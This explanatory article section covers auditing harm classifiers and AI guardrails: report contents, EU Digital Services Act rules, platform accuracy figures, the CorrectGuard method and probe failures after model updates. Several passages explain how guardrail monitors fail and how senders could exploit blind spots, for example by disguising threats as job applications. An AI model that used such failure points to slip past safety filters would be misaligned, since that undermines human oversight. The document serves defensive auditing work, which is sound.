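A map of blind spots would help the people the classifier is meant to stop, so an operator should limit who can read it, as Anthropic does with Clio's safety results. Paid testers who can see a classifier's decisions also learn where it fails, so an operator should choose them carefully and quickly fix the failures they find.

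Secrecy only delays adaptation, however. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn how a classifier behaves from its decisions. Blocki and colleagues apply a principle from cryptography, that an audit should work even if everyone knows the method. In their model, the adversary knows how likely each target is to be inspected, but not which one the defender will inspect that day.

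An auditor can divide the material in the same way. The method, the minimum number of labels per region and the sampling rules can be open to anyone who has to judge the audit. The current random sample and the list of unrepaired blind spots should stay with the few people who need them. The operator should assume that senders will eventually find every blind spot, and set earlier repair deadlines for the ones that senders could move into more easily.

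## Reporting the audit and repairing the classifier

Even if only a few people are allowed to see the full map, they need enough detail to check the auditor's claims. A recall of 80% means little to a reader who doesn't know which messages it covers or how the auditor chose them.

### What the auditor should report

The report should include:

- the population and dates, and any traffic the audit left out;
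- the versions of the classifier, its threshold and the written policy that defines harm;
- the method for drawing regions, in enough detail for someone else to assign a new input to one;
- the sampling design, and the number of labels in each region for inputs with and without an alert;
- a confidence interval for every estimated rate;
- the labeller's own sensitivity and false positive rate, and the number of checks behind them;
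- the share of traffic in regions with too few labels to judge.

Pinterest's record-keeping is a good example to follow. For every daily run, Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items and their weights, the labels and the versions of the prompt, policy and labelling model used to produce them, and the width of the confidence interval. Staff can then trace any figure back to the items used to calculate it.

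The last item on the list is easy to leave out. The table below shows what an audit of the invented filter might find with 3,500 labels, assuming every label is correct.

| Region | Share of traffic | Alerts labelled (harmful) | Other messages labelled (harmful) | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and insults | 20% | 300 (265) | 1,000 (2) | 95% (about 85% to 99%) |
| Job applications | 10% | 300 (0) | 300 (0) | unknown |
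| Translation requests | 5% | no alerts | 1,000 (30) | 0% |
| Everything else | 65% | 300 (133) | 300 (0) | unknown |

Recall is unknown in regions that hold 75% of the traffic, and the auditor should say so near the top of the report.

From this table, an auditor could write a justified finding:

> From 1 to 14 June, the filter raised no alerts on 50,000 translation requests. Reviewers who read both languages labelled a random 1,000 of them and judged 30 harmful. We estimate that the filter missed between 1,000 and 2,100 harmful requests among the 50,000.

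The same table could also lead to an overclaim:

> The filter is reliable outside translation requests. We found no missed harmful messages in "everything else", which makes up 65% of traffic, so recall there is 100%.

The first finding gives the dates, counts and uncertainty, but no speculation about why the filter fails. The filter raised no alerts in the region during those two weeks, so its recall there was certainly zero, and only the number of misses is an estimate.

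A small clean sample doesn't prove the second finding. By the rule of three, finding no harmful messages among 300 labelled ones is compatible with a harmful share of up to 1%, or about 6,500 missed messages. The filter caught about 400 in that region, so its recall could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Calling the filter "reliable" also overlooks job applications, where all 300 labelled alerts were false. A justified finding would be that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged messages were harmful, and that the sample was too small to estimate recall.

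### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires some of this reporting. Under Article 15(1)(e), online services must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by each of the 24 official languages of the member states.

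The European Commission set the reporting format in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Very large platforms report every six months and other services every year. In the template, providers must fill in accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. For the figures by language, they count an item in several languages under the language that contains the violation, and leave out items whose violation is only in the images.

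Providers must also describe how they calculated the indicators and, where possible, how the indicators vary between groups such as demographic categories or types of product. Miss rates and false positive rates are optional. A separate field must contain a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to violating content.

These rules cover less than an auditor needs. The template has no column for the number of labels or a confidence interval, and the instructions don't specify which items to use when measuring the indicators. The instructions refer to recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violating content that the system failed to remove. A breakdown by language would also spread a blind spot such as translation requests across many rows.

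### What platforms have published

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format, which eight large platforms published for July to December 2025. The accuracy, precision and recall in these reports make a simple check possible. If all three come from the same set of items, they determine what share of that set was violating:

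share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The formula divides the share of decisions that were wrong by the number of misses and false alarms per violating item. The last column of the table applies it to the platforms' figures, with ranges where rounding affects the result.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
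| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95% to 98% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |

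The platforms seem to have measured very different things. TikTok's figures are consistent with a test set of almost entirely violating content, which can't be a random sample of its videos. YouTube's figures are consistent with a test set in which about 1% of items were violating. On such a set, a classifier that never raised an alert would also be right 98.9% of the time. YouTube's recall of 0.15% may mean that its automated systems miss nearly everything, or that it counts violations left to human moderators as misses. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the figure. The table doesn't establish that TikTok's classifiers are better than YouTube's.

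Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of items, because 94% precision and 95% recall guarantee an accuracy of at least about 88%. They may be averages over several systems or countries, or Snapchat may define one of the measures differently. Averaging could also have distorted the implied shares for the other platforms.

The language breakdown was patchy too. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content.

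Outsiders should be able to check some of the other numbers against a public EU database where platforms record each moderation decision. But YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, and the database contained only 170,000 of them.

### Auditing inputs that nobody may read

Labelling a random sample requires access to the inputs, which privacy rules may limit. In ordinary use, Clio discards small clusters and any cluster whose summary contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues drop both safeguards for safety work, and the results can then be linked to individual accounts. Even then, Clio leaves out some customers, including trusted organizations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. An auditor who cannot access some of the traffic should report how much is missing. An operator that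 merges small regions before publishing a map should say so, because merging can hide a blind spot.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second model to estimate whether a guardrail (a safety filter for an AI system) decided correctly on inputs that no person may read. The researchers run the guardrail on public data with known labels and record which decisions were right. They train the second model on these examples to predict whether a decision is right, given the input and the decision. It can then assess the guardrail's decisions on private inputs.

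The researchers used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks on chatbots and ordinary text. They tested the method on each dataset in turn, using only the others as examples, to imitate traffic that the second model had not seen. The three guardrails were right on 58%, 68% and 69% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether each guardrail was right in up to 84%, 79% and 83% of cases. Assuming that every decision was right would only have matched the guardrail's own accuracy, so the gain was 11 to 26 percentage points. But for the second guardrail, Qwen3Guard, the best version helped on only six of the 13 datasets.

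Some agreements also forbid models to read the input. For these cases, the researchers reduced each text's embedding to 3,072 ones and zeros and added noise. This worked much less well. One guardrail improved by 3 points, another improved by 1 point, and the third got slightly worse.

The method can't replace labels for estimating error rates. In the versions that output probabilities, the estimated chance that a decision was right differed from the actual share of right decisions by at least 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions. An operator who accepted only the 24% to 36% of decisions that the best evaluators ranked as most reliable could keep the error rate among them to 10%, compared with 33% to 44% for all decisions. The operator could send the rest to a stronger automated check.

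Rare errors make the task harder. The averages for the most accurate guardrail imply that the second model wrongly marked about one in ten correct decisions as errors. At that rate, it would mark almost 100,000 of the invented filter's correct decisions as errors while catching about 4,650 of the filter's 7,500 actual errors. A region where the second model marks unusually many decisions as errors might still be worth investigating, unless the second model shares the filter's weakness there.

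### Choosing a repair

Once the auditor has confirmed a blind spot with new labels, the operator can lower the threshold there, add training data, or send the inputs to human reviewers. In a region full of false alarms, the operator can also switch the classifier off.

A separate threshold is the quickest repair. The following table uses made-up scores to show how it might work for the invented filter's 50,000 translation requests.

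| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (current) | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.30 | 450 | 1,050 | 485 | 48% |
| 0.10 | 900 | 600 | 2,425 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 1,350 | 150 | 14,550 | 8% |

Each step down in the threshold catches another 450 harmful messages but adds more false alarms than the step before. The first step adds about one false alarm for each extra harmful message caught, the second about four and the third about 27. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, 0.10 is the best of these thresholds, and 0.02 is worse than leaving the filter unchanged.

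Applying the new threshold only to this region limits the number of extra false alarms. If harmless messages elsewhere had similar scores, a threshold of 0.10 for all traffic would cause about 49,500 false alarms. But a regional threshold requires the system to recognize translation requests, and any it misses still get the old threshold. The extra false alarms also fall on one group of users, such as people who need translations to deal with a landlord or a doctor.

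If the harmful messages score no higher than harmless ones, no threshold will separate them, and the classifier needs new training data. A team that adds only harmful translations may teach the classifier to treat the word "translate" as a sign of harm. The new data should include many harmless translations, especially ones that differ from the harmful ones by a few words. Retraining can also change scores in regions where the classifier was working well. The team should keep the labels for the final test out of the training data, or the repair will look better than it is.

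Human review suits regions where the classifier can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones. At 30 seconds each, reading all 50,000 translation requests would take more than 400 hours. Reviewing only those that score above 0.10 would take about 28 hours and find 900 of the 1,500 harmful ones. The reviewers could also clear the 2,425 false alarms before they affected anyone. However, human review causes delays, reduces users' privacy, and is distressing work for the reviewers, who also make mistakes.

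For job applications, it is safer to let the classifier keep scoring messages without acting on the scores, and to keep labelling a random sample, than to switch it off. In the invented data, switching it off would remove 4,000 of the filter's 5,500 false alarms and raise its overall precision from 59% to 84%, without missing any harmful messages it now catches. But a real auditor would know only that 300 labelled alerts were all false, so up to about 40 of the 4,000 could be harmful. The operator would also be deliberately creating a blind spot, which people could learn to exploit by disguising threats as job applications.

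### Redrawing the map after each change

Every repair makes part of the map out of date, and an update to the model that a classifier is built on can do the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of such updates on probes, which are small classifiers that score a prompt from a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts raised an alert, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

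The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, replaced the basic version. That drop of more than half came when an instruction-following Mistral model replaced its predecessor, and recall also fell, from 74% to 37%.

A common test of classifiers would have missed both changes. It measures how often a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and the result fell by less than 0.01 each time. Harmful prompts still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, but the updates had shifted and stretched all the scores, so the old threshold now divided the prompts at a different point.

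Most operators would probably see smaller changes. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a basic model with one trained to follow instructions. In the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, three of nine rates changed by a factor of two or more. The groups also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference. The results apply most directly to probes, since a filter that runs on a separate model is affected only when that model changes.

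An update can also affect one region much more than the rest. When the small Microsoft model Phi-3-mini was replaced by Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's overall false alarm rate rose by only about 17%, but its alerts more than doubled on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous. An operator who rechecked only the overall rate would have missed the larger increase.

Shire and Kim undid much of the damage without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the results. This brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. In the case with the largest rise, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after they reset the threshold. Measuring that loss also requires labelled harmful prompts.

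The labels from an earlier audit are still useful after the classifier changes, because they apply to the messages, not the classifier. The auditor can run the new version on the stored sample and recalculate every rate the same day. With a threshold of 0.10, for example, the invented filter would catch about 18 of the 30 harmful translation requests in the sample, a recall of 60% (interval 41% to 77%). If the operator used those labels to choose the threshold, the auditor needs labels on new messages to test it. Either way, the auditor should also draw a new sample of current traffic, since senders may have reacted to the repair.

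The labelling model can change too. Dobi and colleagues use a fixed version when they can and test every update against labels from policy experts, because recall differed by more than ten points between the models they compared. When a policy changes, they periodically relabel older samples under the new definition. Without these steps, an operator could mistake a change in the labels for a change in the classifier.
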